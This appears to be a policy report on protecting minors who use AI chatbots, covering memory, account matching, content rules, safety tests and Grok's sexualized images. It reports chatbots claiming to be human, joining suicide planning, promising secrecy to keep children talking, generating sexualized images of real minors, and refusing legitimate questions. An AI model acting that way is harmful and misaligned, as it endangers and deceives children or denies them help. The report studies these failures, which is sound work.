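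New York requires platforms to offer at least one way to verify age, and one route of appeal, that doesn't need a government ID. A platform may presume that a user is an adult if every method it offers is inconclusive and it doesn't otherwise know that the user is a minor. This protects adults without identity documents, but it also gives teenagers a reason to produce inconclusive results, for example by taking blurred selfies. Rescorla and Cooper would instead cap the share of adults who fail every method on offer. New York's final rules require testers to measure how often a method wrongly rejects adults, but they set no such cap and don't require platforms to publish the results.

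## What carries over between accounts, and what returns after removal?

Platforms attach age classes, parental settings and chat histories to accounts, and a person can open another account in a few minutes. The chatbot's memory of the user, the platform's judgment of the user's age, and a parent's settings may or may not carry over to the new account. A harmful AI character that a platform has removed may also return, because someone can upload it again from a different account. Memory, age judgments, parental settings and removals can each carry over without the others. For example, a platform could apply a child's age to her second account but give the chatbot there no memory of what she wrote on the first.

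### What chatbots remember

Talking to a language model does not change it, so to make a chatbot remember someone, the operator stores details or whole conversations and adds some of them to the text the model receives next time. The operator therefore chooses how long to keep these records and on which accounts the chatbot can use them.

In late 2024, Meta began letting Meta AI remember details from one-to-one chats on WhatsApp and Messenger, according to Meta's *Building Toward a Smarter, More Personalized Assistant* (2025). Users can tell it to remember something, and it also saves some details automatically. Meta says that accounts linked in its Accounts Center share this memory, so a girl who mentions a breakup on Messenger may later get answers shaped by it on Instagram. Dataconomy (2026) reported that in April 2026 Meta began turning Accounts Center into a broader login called Meta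 Account. People can still keep separate Meta Accounts for different apps.

After a user unlinks accounts, Meta stops combining their information for ads and recommendations within seven days, but information it has already combined stays combined, according to Meta's *How we use your information across your accounts*.

According to Snap's *My AI*, Snap stores what users send to the chatbot and what it replies until the user deletes the chats or closes the account. Messages between friends on Snapchat disappear by default, so a teenager may not expect a chat in the same inbox to last. Snap also uses My AI chats to personalize the app, including its ads. Parents can't read the chats. If they switch My AI off, the old chats apparently stay in storage, since Snap mentions only deletion by the user.

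X may share a user's profile, posts, interests and past exchanges with Grok's developer, xAI, to personalize Grok's answers on X, although users can opt out. According to Redact, a privacy software vendor, another setting lets Grok remember past conversations and is on by default. X removes deleted conversations within 30 days unless it has to keep them for security or legal reasons. The standalone Grok app has its own deletion controls, according to xAI (2025), so someone who has used Grok in both places has to delete their history in each. The Decoder's *xAI adds memory feature to Grok chatbot for personalized responses* reported that xAI left out the EU and the UK when it introduced memory in the app.

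Meta, Snap and X describe no shorter storage period for minors in their published explanations of chatbot memory. Something a 13-year-old tells a chatbot can therefore still be stored when she is 18, unless she deletes it. xAI requires users aged 13 to 17 to have a parent's permission, but Grok has minimal means of identifying teenagers, according to Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X*.

### Memory that the user controls

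In the Drexel study of overreliance, users felt attached partly because the chatbot remembered their shared past. Namvarpour and colleagues recommend giving users control over memory, letting them take their data elsewhere and supporting those who want to leave. They cite research suggesting that people may struggle both to keep chat histories they value and to remove things they regret confiding. A control that serves both needs has to let users keep or delete individual items. Otherwise, a teenager who regrets one message about her family can remove it only by losing months of a story she was writing with the chatbot.

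Deleting a detail also has to remove every copy of it. Meta warns that Meta AI may still mention a saved detail after the user deletes it, if the detail came up in a recent chat. ChatGPT has a similar problem that few teenagers would expect. OpenAI says that turning memory off leaves past chats in the history, and that ChatGPT may create new memories from them if the user turns memory on again.

Memory controls could also work against a minor. A 14-year-old might delete the remark that revealed her age, or an earlier message about self-harm. The platform should therefore store her age class with the account, where the memory controls can't change it. OpenAI makes a comparable exception for safety and can still use context in rare, high-risk situations when memory is off. The exception has to stay that narrow because a broader one would leave users with little control over memory.

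OpenAI lets parents manage memory settings on a linked teenager's account. Letting parents turn memory off is easy to defend. Letting them read the saved details would be harder to defend, because those details amount to a summary of what the teenager has confided, and parents would learn far more from them than Snap shows parents about My AI.

Most teenagers will probably never open these settings, so the default matters a lot. A cautious default would save nothing about a minor unless the teenager asks the chatbot to remember it. This would make the chatbot less convenient, and some users would mind. Research that Namvarpour and colleagues review suggests that users can feel their relationship with a companion is disrupted when it forgets details. The Drexel study did not test whether memory controls reduce overreliance, so the main reason to offer them is privacy.

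### Soft matching in the Meta consent judgment

Users can link their own accounts, but a teenager who opens a second account to get around a time limit has no reason to link it. The Meta consent judgment therefore also provides for soft matching, which means using signals such as device, phone number or email to infer that unlinked accounts belong to one person. The relevant provisions, sections II.A.7, II.B.6 and II.G.6, cover repeated age checks, time limits across accounts, and notices to parents.

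Without account matching, a 14-year-old could get a new age check by opening another account. At the judgment's 3 percent ceiling for purchased methods, five unrelated attempts would give her a 14 percent chance (1 − 0.97⁵) of passing as an adult at least once. At the first-year ceiling of 7 percent for Meta's own methods, the chance would be 30 percent. The real increase would probably be smaller, because repeated scans of the same face tend to give similar results. Limiting attempts across matched accounts removes much of the advantage of opening new ones.

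The daily two-hour limit also applies to a teenager's total time across matched accounts. Someone who has spent 90 minutes on one account has 30 minutes left on the other.

Under the agreement, parents are to receive notice of new or matched accounts. In its summary of the agreement, Meta promises to notify parents when a teenager "links a secondary account". Including matched accounts is important because, if notice depended only on linking, a teenager could avoid it by leaving the account unlinked.

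Judge Gonzalez Rogers asked about such loopholes before she signed. According to the Daily Journal, she was concerned about ways around the parental controls and about teenagers whose parents are unwilling or unable to monitor their accounts. A notice to parents doesn't help those teenagers, but matching accounts for age checks and time limits still does, because it works without a parent.

Florida, New Mexico and Texas are not parties to the settlement, as EFF points out, so it does not require Meta to match accounts for teenagers there.

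### A supervised 14-year-old opens a second account

Suppose it is late 2027, when the judgment's age checks and product changes should be in place. A 14-year-old in Ohio has an Instagram account with her real birthday. Her father supervises the account, and she has used it for 90 minutes today. On the same phone, she opens a second Instagram account with a new email address, claims to be 21 and doesn't link the new account to the first.

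| Step | If Meta matches the accounts | If Meta makes no match |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-up | Her known age contradicts the new birthday, so Meta has reason to treat her as a teenager at once | She gets the protections for new users who say they are adults, until Meta assesses her age |
| Age check | The limit on repeated attempts covers both accounts | She gets a fresh attempt and may pass as an adult |
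| Time limit | She has 30 minutes left today | She gets another two hours if Meta classes her as a teenager, and has no teenage limit if it classes her as an adult |
| Parental supervision | Her father gets a notice about the account | Her father sees only the first account, and his settings don't apply to the second |
| Meta AI's memory | It starts without the details saved on the first account, unless she links the two | The same |
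| AI characters | They stay closed to her, if Meta still bars minors from them | They open to her if she passes as an adult |

Even without a match, she would probably not pass as an adult, because the ceilings on passing are 3 to 7 percent for her age group. Most girls in her position would therefore get a second teenage account. It would give them two more hours a day without parental supervision, including the weekly list of topics they discuss with Meta AI.

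A notice alone does not move her father's settings to the new account, so he still has to act on it. If she had used a friend's old phone with a new number, Meta would have had little to match.

Keeping the chatbot's memory separate between accounts has a drawback as well as a benefit. If she told Meta AI on the first account that she had stopped eating, the chatbot on the second would not have that information. But Meta uses information across accounts for safety whether or not the user has linked them, so it could pass on a warning that she may be at risk without sharing the conversation.

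### Linking and privacy

Some people have good reasons to keep accounts apart. A gay 16-year-old may have one account that his parents follow and another where he talks to other gay teenagers. A notice that revealed the second account could out him. A teenager with a violent parent may use a separate account to look for help. Adults keep separate accounts too, and Meta can't find teenagers' second accounts without comparing adults' accounts as well.

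Secrecy also helps people who harm children. An adult grooming a 13-year-old may persuade her to move to an account her parents don't know about. That account could look much like the gay teenager's to matching software.

Keeping accounts unlinked already gives less privacy than users may think. Meta combines information across a person's accounts on the same product, such as two Instagram accounts, for safety and other purposes, whether or not the accounts are linked. Soft matching adds new consequences, the most serious of which is telling a parent.

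Some matches will also be wrong, because families share tablets and parents often register a child's account with their own email address or phone number. Suppose a 14-year-old spends 70 minutes on Instagram on the family tablet and her 17-year-old brother spends 60. If Meta wrongly treated them as one person, it would cut them off after a combined two hours, though neither had reached the limit alone. If their mother used the same tablet, Meta might also mistake her account for a teenager's.

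The standard of evidence should depend on how Meta uses the match. If Meta uses it only for age checks and time limits, nobody else has to learn of it, and the user can appeal a mistake. A parent can't unlearn what a notice reveals, so Meta should require stronger evidence before sending one, such as a shared phone number as well as a shared device, and should first ask the teenager whether the account is theirs. Meta could tell the parent that a second account exists without naming it, but a controlling parent might still demand to see the account, and a caring parent would have less information to act on. The case for notifying parents is stronger at 13 than at 17.

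Meta should never merge two accounts' chatbot memories based on a soft match. If the match were wrong, the chatbot could repeat a brother's secrets to his sister.

### Removed characters

The best-documented chatbot copies of real children appeared on Character.AI. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who had become deeply attached to one of its chatbots, died by suicide in February 2024, and his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company. In March 2025, her lawyers found chatbots of him on the platform. Harrison Dupré reports in *Google-Backed Chatbot Platform Caught Hosting AI Impersonations of 14-Year-Old User* that there were at least four, each made by a different user. Accounts registered to minors could open all of them. The lawyers said the chatbots showed his picture and offered calls with a bot that used his voice.

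Nolan (2025) reported in *A mother suing Google and a chatbot site over her son’s suicide* that a simple search was enough to find chatbots based on the son. Character.AI removed them for breaking its terms of service. At one point, three were gone, but a fourth still showed his name and picture and returned an error when someone opened the chat. Platforms therefore need to check that they have removed the profile as well as the chat.

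The Setzer chatbots existed at the same time, and neither source shows that anyone rebuilt one after Character.AI had deleted it. After a separate investigation into chatbots based on the perpetrators and victims of school shootings, Character.AI removed the specific ones reporters had flagged but left many more online, according to Futurism. It also kept recommending such characters to a test account registered to a 14-year-old, including by email.

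Families have sometimes found these chatbots before the company acted. According to Loh in *A girl murdered in 2006 was just revived as an AI chatbot*, Drew Crecente learned from a Google Alert that someone had made a chatbot of his daughter Jennifer, 18 years after her murder. Nolan also mentions chatbots of two dead British teenagers, Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey. Any platform that lets users make characters could face the same problem, and living children are at risk too. For example, a student could make a chatbot that answers questions in a classmate's name.

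Character.AI told reporters that it used industry-standard and custom blocklists, and that it kept adding to them to stop users from creating such characters. A simple blocklist checks a new character's name and description against a list of barred terms. It misses misspelled names and may block an unrelated character that shares a victim's name.

Platforms can also compare profile pictures by perceptual hashing, which turns an image into a short code that changes little when someone crops or resizes it. This finds edited versions of a known photograph but misses a different photograph of the same child. Software can catch a rewritten description by comparing its meaning with that of removed characters' descriptions. Soft matching could reveal a banned creator's new account, but it would not have stopped the Setzer copies, since each had a different creator.

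Automated checks for copies of removed characters raise many false alarms because copies are rare. Character.AI said that users made hundreds of thousands of characters a day. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of 300,000 new characters in a day copy removed ones, and that a filter catches nine of them but wrongly flags one in every 1,000 others. It would flag about 309 characters, and only nine would be copies. Deleting all of them automatically would be unfair to about 300 creators a day, but a small team could review that many before publication.

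## What should a chatbot say and refuse to say to a minor, and how is that tested?

A platform that knows a user is 14 still has to decide what its chatbot may say to her. Few people would defend a chatbot that flirts with her or tells her how to hurt herself. Questions about sex, dieting or drugs are harder, because a refusal can leave a teenager without information she needs. Tests published in 2026 show that chatbots behave better when the operator tells them the user is a teenager, but still miss many signs of danger.

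### Five layers of control

An operator can influence a chatbot's answers through training, hidden instructions, filters, a crisis procedure and human review, and can take the user's age into account in each.

During training, developers decide which answers are acceptable, and contractors rate or correct the model's output by that standard. The model has no actual user at this stage, so developers teach it to account for age with examples in which the same question gets a different answer when the text suggests the user is a child. According to Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026), the company trained Meta AI not to hold romantic conversations with teenagers or give them recipes for alcoholic drinks. More than 75 clinicians also reviewed the chatbot's answers to hundreds of prompts about suicide and self-harm.

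The operator then puts hidden instructions, called a system prompt, ahead of each conversation, and the version used can depend on the age class the platform has assigned to the user. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested such instructions in 32,555 conversations between 18 chatbots and software playing teenagers aged 13 to 17. In about half of the conversations, a system prompt gave the user's age band and told the model to put safety first. The failure rate across 22 safety criteria was 43.3 percent without the prompt and 24.9 percent with it. Every chatbot failed less often with the prompt, but all of them still failed sometimes.

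Models also respond to hints in the conversation that the user is a child. Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026), in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, tested questions that children aged 7 to 11 might ask. Scores rose by 9 to 47 percent when the wording suggested that a child was writing, and by another 10 to 30 percent when the instructions stated the child's age.

Filters are separate programs that check the user's message before the model receives it and the model's reply before the user sees it. For a minor, the platform can block more categories or act on weaker evidence. Filters that look for explicit words miss harm that people describe in ordinary language. In tests for Common Sense Media's report *Meta AI*, the chatbot did not advise telling a trusted adult when given a description of a teacher grooming a student.

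A crisis procedure takes over when a conversation suggests immediate danger. Meta AI gives the user helplines and encourages teenagers to contact a trusted adult. Since July 2026, Meta has also alerted parents who use supervision when a separate AI system finds signs of suicide or self-harm in a teenager's chat. Meta is building a way to alert emergency services about both adults and teenagers. Crisis procedures need to be kept up to date. KORA's *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most*, a 2026 test by a child-safety benchmark project, found that Meta AI had given a teenager with anorexia the number of a hotline that closed in 2023.

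Finally, people can review what the software flags. At Meta, a person checks every flagged chat before the company alerts a parent, and the company sends the alert even if the teenager's intent is ambiguous. Alerts in ambiguous cases will alarm some parents needlessly, and the review means a stranger reads the conversation. Human reviewers are also too slow to approve each answer before a teenager sees it.

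If the platform wrongly classes a 14-year-old as an adult, the chatbot uses its adult instructions and filters, and her parents get no alert. Her only remaining protection comes from hints of her age in her messages and from rules that apply to everyone. The operator should therefore apply its most important prohibitions, such as the ban on giving instructions for suicide, to users of every age.

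### Meta's internal content standards

An August 2025 Reuters article, republished by Global News as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, described a Meta document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The document defined which answers staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when training the company's chatbots. It permitted romantic or "sensual" conversations with children and comments on a child's attractiveness, but prohibited describing children under 13 as sexually desirable. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved it.

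Meta confirmed the document was authentic and removed the passages on romance with children after Reuters asked about them. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, called the passages "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". He said Meta already prohibited sexualized role-play between adults and minors, but admitted it had enforced its rules inconsistently. The company declined to give Reuters the revised document.

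On 15 August, Senator Josh Hawley ordered Meta to preserve its records and hand over documents. In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (Hawley, 2025), he objected that the company had retracted the rules only after they became public. Senator Markey called it "inexplicable" that the passages had been included. Meta's explanation doesn't cover how the passages got past so many reviewers. The rules don't show how often the chatbots behaved this way, but *The Wall Street Journal*'s tests that spring had already found examples.

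Meta replaced the rules in stages. In late August 2025, it said it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide, disordered eating or potentially inappropriate romance with teenagers. The chatbots could previously discuss these topics when Meta considered it "appropriate" (TechBriefly, 2025). The Decoder (2025) reported that a spokesperson called these "interim changes" and admitted that the earlier guidelines had been inadequate.

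In September, Business Insider obtained Meta's new guidelines for contractors. According to Engadget's *Meta has introduced revised guardrails for its AI chatbots*, the guidelines banned romantic role-play if the user was a minor or asked the chatbot to play one, as well as advice to minors about potentially romantic or intimate physical contact. Chatbots could still discuss subjects such as abuse, as long as they did not enable or encourage it.

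In October 2025 Meta adopted a broader standard for teenagers, under which its AI should not give answers that would feel out of place in a film suitable for ages 13 and up. Instagram's stricter Limited Content setting now also makes Meta AI decline more prompts. A film standard is familiar to parents and works well for swearing or dangerous stunts. It works less well for romantic content, because a chatbot speaks directly to the teenager. Lines from a love scene that may suit a 13-year-old audience would be inappropriate for a chatbot to say to a 13-year-old. Film ratings also don't cover a chatbot asking a teenager to stay up and keep talking.

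### Rules for four disputed behaviours

Instructions for teenagers work much better on some behaviours than on others, as these failure rates from Mock and colleagues show.

| What the chatbot got wrong | Without the teen prompt | With the teen prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed a romantic or sexual boundary | 26% | 5% |
| Encouraged or failed to address emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Helped with substance misuse | 56% | 22% |
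| Failed to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |
| Failed to respond properly to self-harm | About 75% | About 75% |

The researchers ran several versions of each scenario and counted the scenario as a failure if the chatbot failed in any of them, so the failure rates for a single conversation would be lower.

#### Romantic role-play

The usual proposal is a complete ban for minors, as in Meta's contractor guidelines. Banning chatbots from playing a minor also protects children, because the user may be an adult who wants to harm them. *CAREBench* (2026) tests how models respond to such adults and to children, and found consequential safety gaps in every model tested.

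A broader ban would block more useful conversations. Meta's rule on physical contact, read literally, could stop a chatbot from helping a 16-year-old tell her boyfriend that she doesn't want him to touch her. A narrower rule would stop the chatbot from taking part in a romance with a minor but let it answer questions about relationships, consent and contraception. Even the narrower rule would end the practice conversations that helped one user in the Drexel study talk to a crush. The chatbot's answers would also have to depend on who the teenager is asking about. KORA found that seven of 11 apps coached a child on getting closer to a man in his twenties.

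#### Claiming to be human

AI characters on Meta's platforms told Common Sense Media's testers that they had families and went to school. One claimed to have seen a tester in the hallway. Under the proposed rule, a chatbot must say it is an AI when someone asks and must never claim to have a human life.

The main drawback is for fiction, since a teenager writing a detective story may not want the detective to keep mentioning that he is software. A character could stay in role during an obvious story and drop the role when the user sincerely asks whether it is real, but the model may misjudge which questions are sincere. *Are Chatbots Safe for Kids?* (Prothero, 2025) reports that Character.AI instead puts a disclaimer in every chat. The disclaimer doesn't interrupt the story, but a character can contradict it in the next message. A truthful label also does not remove the difficulty adolescents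 may have in telling simulated empathy from human understanding, which the American Psychological Association warns about in advice Prothero quotes.

#### Discouraging the user from leaving

Prothero reports that companion chatbots have urged testers posing as teenagers to ignore friends' warnings about their chatbot use. In KORA's test, one app promised a lonely 10-year-old never to leave and to keep her secret. Another went along with a teenager who skipped sports practice to keep talking. A sensible rule would require the chatbot to accept a goodbye, never act hurt or promise secrecy, and encourage contact with other people.

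This rule does a teenager little harm, unless the chatbot mentions other people so often that it seems to be trying to get rid of her. In a crisis, the chatbot should also keep talking until she has reached someone who can help. The rule is harder to satisfy than it appears from the table. On emotional dependence, many answers moved from failing the criterion to only partly meeting it, and the share that fully met it rose from about 4 to 18 percent.

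#### Self-harm, eating disorders and drugs

Meta's simplest rule is to avoid certain subjects. It tells parents that its assistant "will not engage" with teenagers on subjects such as suicide and eating disorders and will point them to help when appropriate. This keeps the assistant from giving dangerous instructions, but it can also turn away a teenager who has finally decided to talk. Common Sense Media found that Meta AI sometimes answered legitimate questions about friendship, growing up or emotional support with "Sorry, I can't help", while joining in with harmful plans. Meta has since said it is using the clinicians' feedback to keep Meta AI from ending such conversations too abruptly.

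Clinical guidance favours asking about self-harm, which a chatbot that refuses the whole subject can't do. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports conversations between chatbots and a simulated 13-year-old girl. In one of them, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 asked in their first replies whether she was thinking of hurting herself.

A better rule would have the chatbot refuse instructions that could cause harm, including dieting plans for someone with signs of an eating disorder, but give information that keeps people safe. A teenager whose friend has passed out after taking a pill needs to know to call an ambulance, and a lecture about drugs would waste time. The two kinds of request are hard to tell apart because a user can present a harmful request as worry about a friend.

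Even with the teen prompt, chatbots also failed the criterion on mental health diagnosis in 60 percent of cases. A chatbot can explain what panic attacks are and suggest seeing a doctor without telling a 15-year-old that she has a disorder. Some teenagers will find that answer unsatisfying, particularly if they can't easily see a doctor.

### Tests of the products teenagers use

On 28 August 2025, two weeks after the Reuters article, Common Sense Media released its assessment of Meta AI. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1200*, the organization worked with Stanford clinicians and used accounts with teenage birthdays to test the assistant and AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp, Facebook and the standalone app. Some testers explicitly disclosed self-harm and got no crisis resources. The chatbots joined in planning a joint suicide, gave weight-loss advice to a tester who showed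 signs of an eating disorder, and played out drug use. Meta AI's memory recorded one tester's falling weight but not that she loved her sister, and the chatbot mentioned her weight again in later chats.

Common Sense Media rated Meta AI an "unacceptable" risk and advised that nobody under 18 use it. The assessment gives examples of what the safeguards let through but doesn't include failure rates. The examples range in seriousness from silence about self-harm to a joke about drinking ten energy drinks. However, testers found that Meta AI filtered sexual content for teenagers much better than before.

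In November 2025, Common Sense Media again criticized Meta AI, in a test that also covered ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Meta replied that the test predated important updates, Education Week (2025) reported. Meta has since closed its AI characters to teenagers. The August findings about those characters still show what Meta had released to teenagers, but they no longer describe what users get when Meta correctly identifies them as teenagers.

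Common Sense Media now publishes its testing standards in *How we conduct AI risk assessments*, which requires a product to detect at least 95 percent of clear crisis disclosures. A chatbot that only just met this standard would miss one in 20. Common Sense Media also discloses that its funders include makers of some of the products it tests.

KORA tested 11 apps, including Meta AI, Snapchat's My AI and TikTok's AI. Software posed as children aged 10 to 12 and 13 to 17, and an AI judge failed 47 percent of the 1,144 conversations. The best app got a B. KORA also checked sign-up, settings and policies, and found that these looked safer than the conversations were. Inspecting a platform's parental controls would therefore be a poor way to judge how its chatbot talks to children.

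KORA held four conversations with each app about each of 26 risks. That is enough for a rough overall score, but four conversations reveal little about any single risk. A chatbot that failed one conversation in five would still pass all four 41 percent of the time (0.8⁴). A chatbot would have to detect 59 clear disclosures in a row for a tester to be 95 percent confident that it detects at least 95 percent of them.

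For a study published in March 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN tested 10 chatbots by posing as 13-year-old boys who wanted to plan violence. Eight were willing to help, but My AI refused most of the time, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. But a good result on one subject doesn't mean a chatbot is safe on another. In KORA's test, My AI taught a 14-year-old precise fighting techniques.

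### Companion chatbots in a suicidal crisis

Liao and colleagues, from Singapore's media regulator and the research group FAR.AI, published their evaluation in October 2026. They tested whether chatbots respond differently once a user moves from thinking about suicide to planning it, a point at which clinicians would step in more urgently.

The researchers wrote six personas, including a 13-year-old girl and a 17-year-old boy, and had a language model play each one at both stages. The model talked to Replika, three Character.AI characters and four general chatbots, ten times for each persona at each stage, which made 960 conversations of 20 turns. Another model, GPT-5.4, checked every chatbot reply for nine harmful behaviours, such as validating harmful beliefs or taking the place of professional care, and seven protective ones, such as giving a crisis line. One reply could count as several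 behaviours.

| Chatbot | Conversations with five or more harmful behaviours | Average number, suicidal thoughts | Average number, suicidal plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI "Therapist" | 92.5% | 12 | 18 |
| Character.AI "Bully Cheerleader" | 86.7% | 15 | 20 |
| Character.AI "Best Friend" | 85.0% | 11 | 21 |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% | 9 | 15 |
| Replika | 76.7% | 6 | 18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% | About 5 | About 4 |
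| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% | 3 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% | Under 2 | Under 2 |

The companion apps got worse when the danger became more explicit. With the 13-year-old girl, their average rose from 9.5 harmful behaviours to 16, while the general chatbots stayed at 6.2. The kind "Best Friend" persona had the highest average of all at the planning stage. Grok's replies showed full recognition of the risk in 85 percent of conversations but were still harmful in most of them. When user personas had suicidal thoughts, companion apps referred them to crisis help in only 5 percent of conversations, compared with 83 percent for the general chatbots.

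Filters also activated late. In one conversation with an adult persona, Character.AI's filter did not activate until turn 18, long after the persona had begun describing a plan, and the harmful replies resumed in the next turn.

The differences between products are so large that scoring errors are unlikely to explain them all, but the exact numbers are less certain. Six experts approved the definitions of the behaviours, but their approval doesn't show that GPT-5.4 applied them correctly. GPT-5.4 may also have favoured GPT-5.5, a model from the same company. The conversations used the public mode available to any user, so they don't show how protections for registered teenagers would have performed. All the personas were Singaporean, and some wrote in Singlish, which the models may handle less well than American English.

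### Why one question is not enough

Asking a chatbot one dangerous question tests only whether it refuses that question, not how it handles a longer conversation. Teenagers may reveal a problem gradually, turn down help or keep asking after a refusal. To test this, Mock and colleagues copied a conversation at the point where the chatbot set a limit and continued each copy with a different reply from the teenager. In one copy she accepted the limit, and in another she used emotional pressure to keep asking.

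Without the teen prompt, pressure raised the failure rate by about 12 percentage points for both substance misuse and mental health diagnosis. With the prompt, the increase was 4 points for substance misuse but still 10 for diagnosis. A single-question test would have missed these added failures because it would have recorded only the first refusal.

The reasoning that some models generate before replying suggests why this happens. When a model skipped or delayed a required step, such as suggesting a counsellor, it almost always cited the teenager's refusal in its reasoning. Respecting a refusal is usually good manners, but here it can leave a teenager at risk with no one but the chatbot. At the start of conversations, models also mentioned about 30 percent of warning signs in their reasoning without treating them as risks.

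Small error rates also add up over a conversation. If each reply independently had a 98 percent chance of being safe, about a third of 20-reply conversations would contain at least one unsafe reply (1 − 0.98²⁰). Actual replies are not independent, because the model builds on the conversation so far, and one bad answer can make the next more likely. Arif and colleagues found that the quality of answers to simulated children dropped by as much as 0.96 points on a five-point scale during longer conversations.

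Twenty exchanges are still few compared with months of daily use, so none of these tests could detect an attachment that builds slowly or show what a chatbot does with a year-old memory.

### What testers posing as teenagers can show

Adult testers or an automated program can use an account set to a teenager's age to check whether a chatbot gives a particular answer to accounts of that age. They can repeat the prompt to estimate how often it gives that answer, and send the same prompt from an adult account to see whether the age setting makes a difference. A single bad answer disproves a company's claim that its chatbot never gives such answers.

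Such tests can't show how many real teenagers get these answers, because testers deliberately raise dangerous subjects. They also can't measure harm. The personas may not write the way teenagers do. Clinicians rated the simulated teenagers in SAFE-Teen "very realistic" in seven of 12 assessments and "mostly realistic" in the other five, but no actual teenagers checked them. The AI judge's ratings of the chatbots' answers agreed only moderately with the clinicians' ratings (0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement).

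Test results also depend on which version of a chatbot is tested. Mock and colleagues connected directly to the models, without the filters and crisis procedures that a platform adds. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 had the lowest failure rate with the teen prompt, 7.5 percent, but Meta AI on Instagram could do better or worse. Testers can reach the real product through a new test account, but that account lacks the friends and viewing history that a platform might use to infer that its owner is a teenager.

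Most of these tests measure harmful answers much more thoroughly than needless refusals, so a company could score well by making its chatbot refuse anything that mentions sex, food or drugs. Testers could discourage this by pairing each dangerous request with a legitimate question on the same subject, such as a request for an extreme diet and a question about what to eat before a swimming race. If they published both error rates, parents and regulators could see how often a chatbot refused legitimate questions as well as how often it answered dangerous ones.

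## What if the chatbot answers in public threads or group chats?

In a public thread or group chat, the ages of the people who read the answer and the person it is about matter as well as the age of the person who asks. Any of them may be younger than the asker, and the person it is about may not be in the conversation. When an adult asks for a picture of a 15-year-old girl, correctly identifying the adult's age doesn't protect her or the children who see the picture.

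After the chatbot posts a reply, a platform can still protect young readers by hiding it from accounts it classes as minors. It can do much less for a person depicted in a picture the chatbot has made, because she may never have joined the platform, and strangers may have saved the picture by the time she finds out. The chatbot can protect her in time only by refusing to make the picture.

### Grok on X

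Grok's developer, xAI (now SpaceX Super Intelligence), opened image generation and editing to all users in December 2025, according to a Virginia lawsuit described by Rankin (2026) in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*. Many X users then asked Grok for sexualized versions of photographs of real people, and Grok posted the results publicly.

Some of the people depicted were minors. One was a schoolgirl whose selfie Grok altered, according to Briefly's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says* (2026). Having the correct birthday on her account does not protect a girl when someone else requests the image.

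#### Estimates of scale

The most widely quoted estimate is that Grok publicly posted about 3 million sexualized images on X in 11 days, from 29 December 2025 to 8 January 2026. It comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which used AI to help classify a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok posted in that period (MLex, *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days*, 2026). The group counted 12,995 images in the sample, or 65 percent, as sexualized (The Decoder, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*). Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* puts the group's estimate for sexualized images of children at 23,000.

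A random sample of this size estimates the overall share to within about one percentage point. The definition of "sexualized", which included pictures of people in underwear or swimwear, therefore affects the estimate more than chance does. The estimate for children is less precise because it rests on only about 101 images. Sampling error alone could put the true figure anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000, and some of the judgments about who looked under 18 were probably wrong.

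According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, the researchers did not examine the prompts or original photographs, or determine whether anyone had consented. The 3 million images may therefore include some that adults made from pictures of themselves and some of people who do not exist.

Other counts are lower but of the same order of magnitude. The Decoder also reports at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women in nine days, or at least 200,000 a day, compared with about 273,000 a day in the 11-day estimate. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Demands Action from xAI* (2026) cites an analysis that found about 6,700 sexually suggestive images an hour over one day, or about 161,000 in total.

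#### What the companies changed

On 8 and 9 January, X limited the image feature to paying users. A paid subscription does not show whether the person in a photograph is an adult or has agreed to the edit. Virginia argues that the change merely made the images profitable.

Late on 14 January, xAI said it had restricted image editing for all users, according to Reuters' *California AG sends cease and desist letter to xAI on deepfake images* (2026). The limits were meant to stop Grok on X from editing real people into revealing clothes. This was a better rule because it depended on who was in the picture rather than who was asking. But Engadget reported that the standalone Grok app could apparently still make such images. Anyone who made one there could post it on X, so the restriction needed to cover every version of the product.

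Removing the existing images was also slow. The Center for Countering Digital Hate found that 29 percent of the sexualized images of minors in its sample were still accessible after X introduced its restrictions.

#### The proceedings so far

The UK communications regulator opened a case on 12 January 2026 under the country's online safety law. Digital Policy Alert (2026) records that on 3 February the regulator found it had no jurisdiction over xAI itself in this investigation. In February and March, the regulator audited X and Grok using accounts and devices it controlled.

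Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, concerns a narrower case that followed the audit period. It reports that accounts that had not passed an age check could still open age-gated pornography on X in certain circumstances. X fixed the flaw, which was not directly related to the reports about Grok. Ofcom then set aside its assessment of X's duties to child users, without making findings, to concentrate on illegal content, including intimate image abuse and child sexual abuse material. The investigation therefore now deals mainly with harm to the people in the pictures, and much less with what children may have seen.

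The European Commission, the EU's executive body, opened its own investigation on 26 January. It is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to the platform, and whether X should have sent regulators a special risk report first (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The case was still unresolved on 3 December, when Vergnolle called it a test of whether the EU can enforce its rules (*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, 2026).

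None of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, according to Vergnolle, who argues that X should have included it as part of its service or a related system. In the reports, X also treats the protection of minors mostly as a matter of age checks and platform access, which don't protect a child whose photograph someone else uploads. In one report, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

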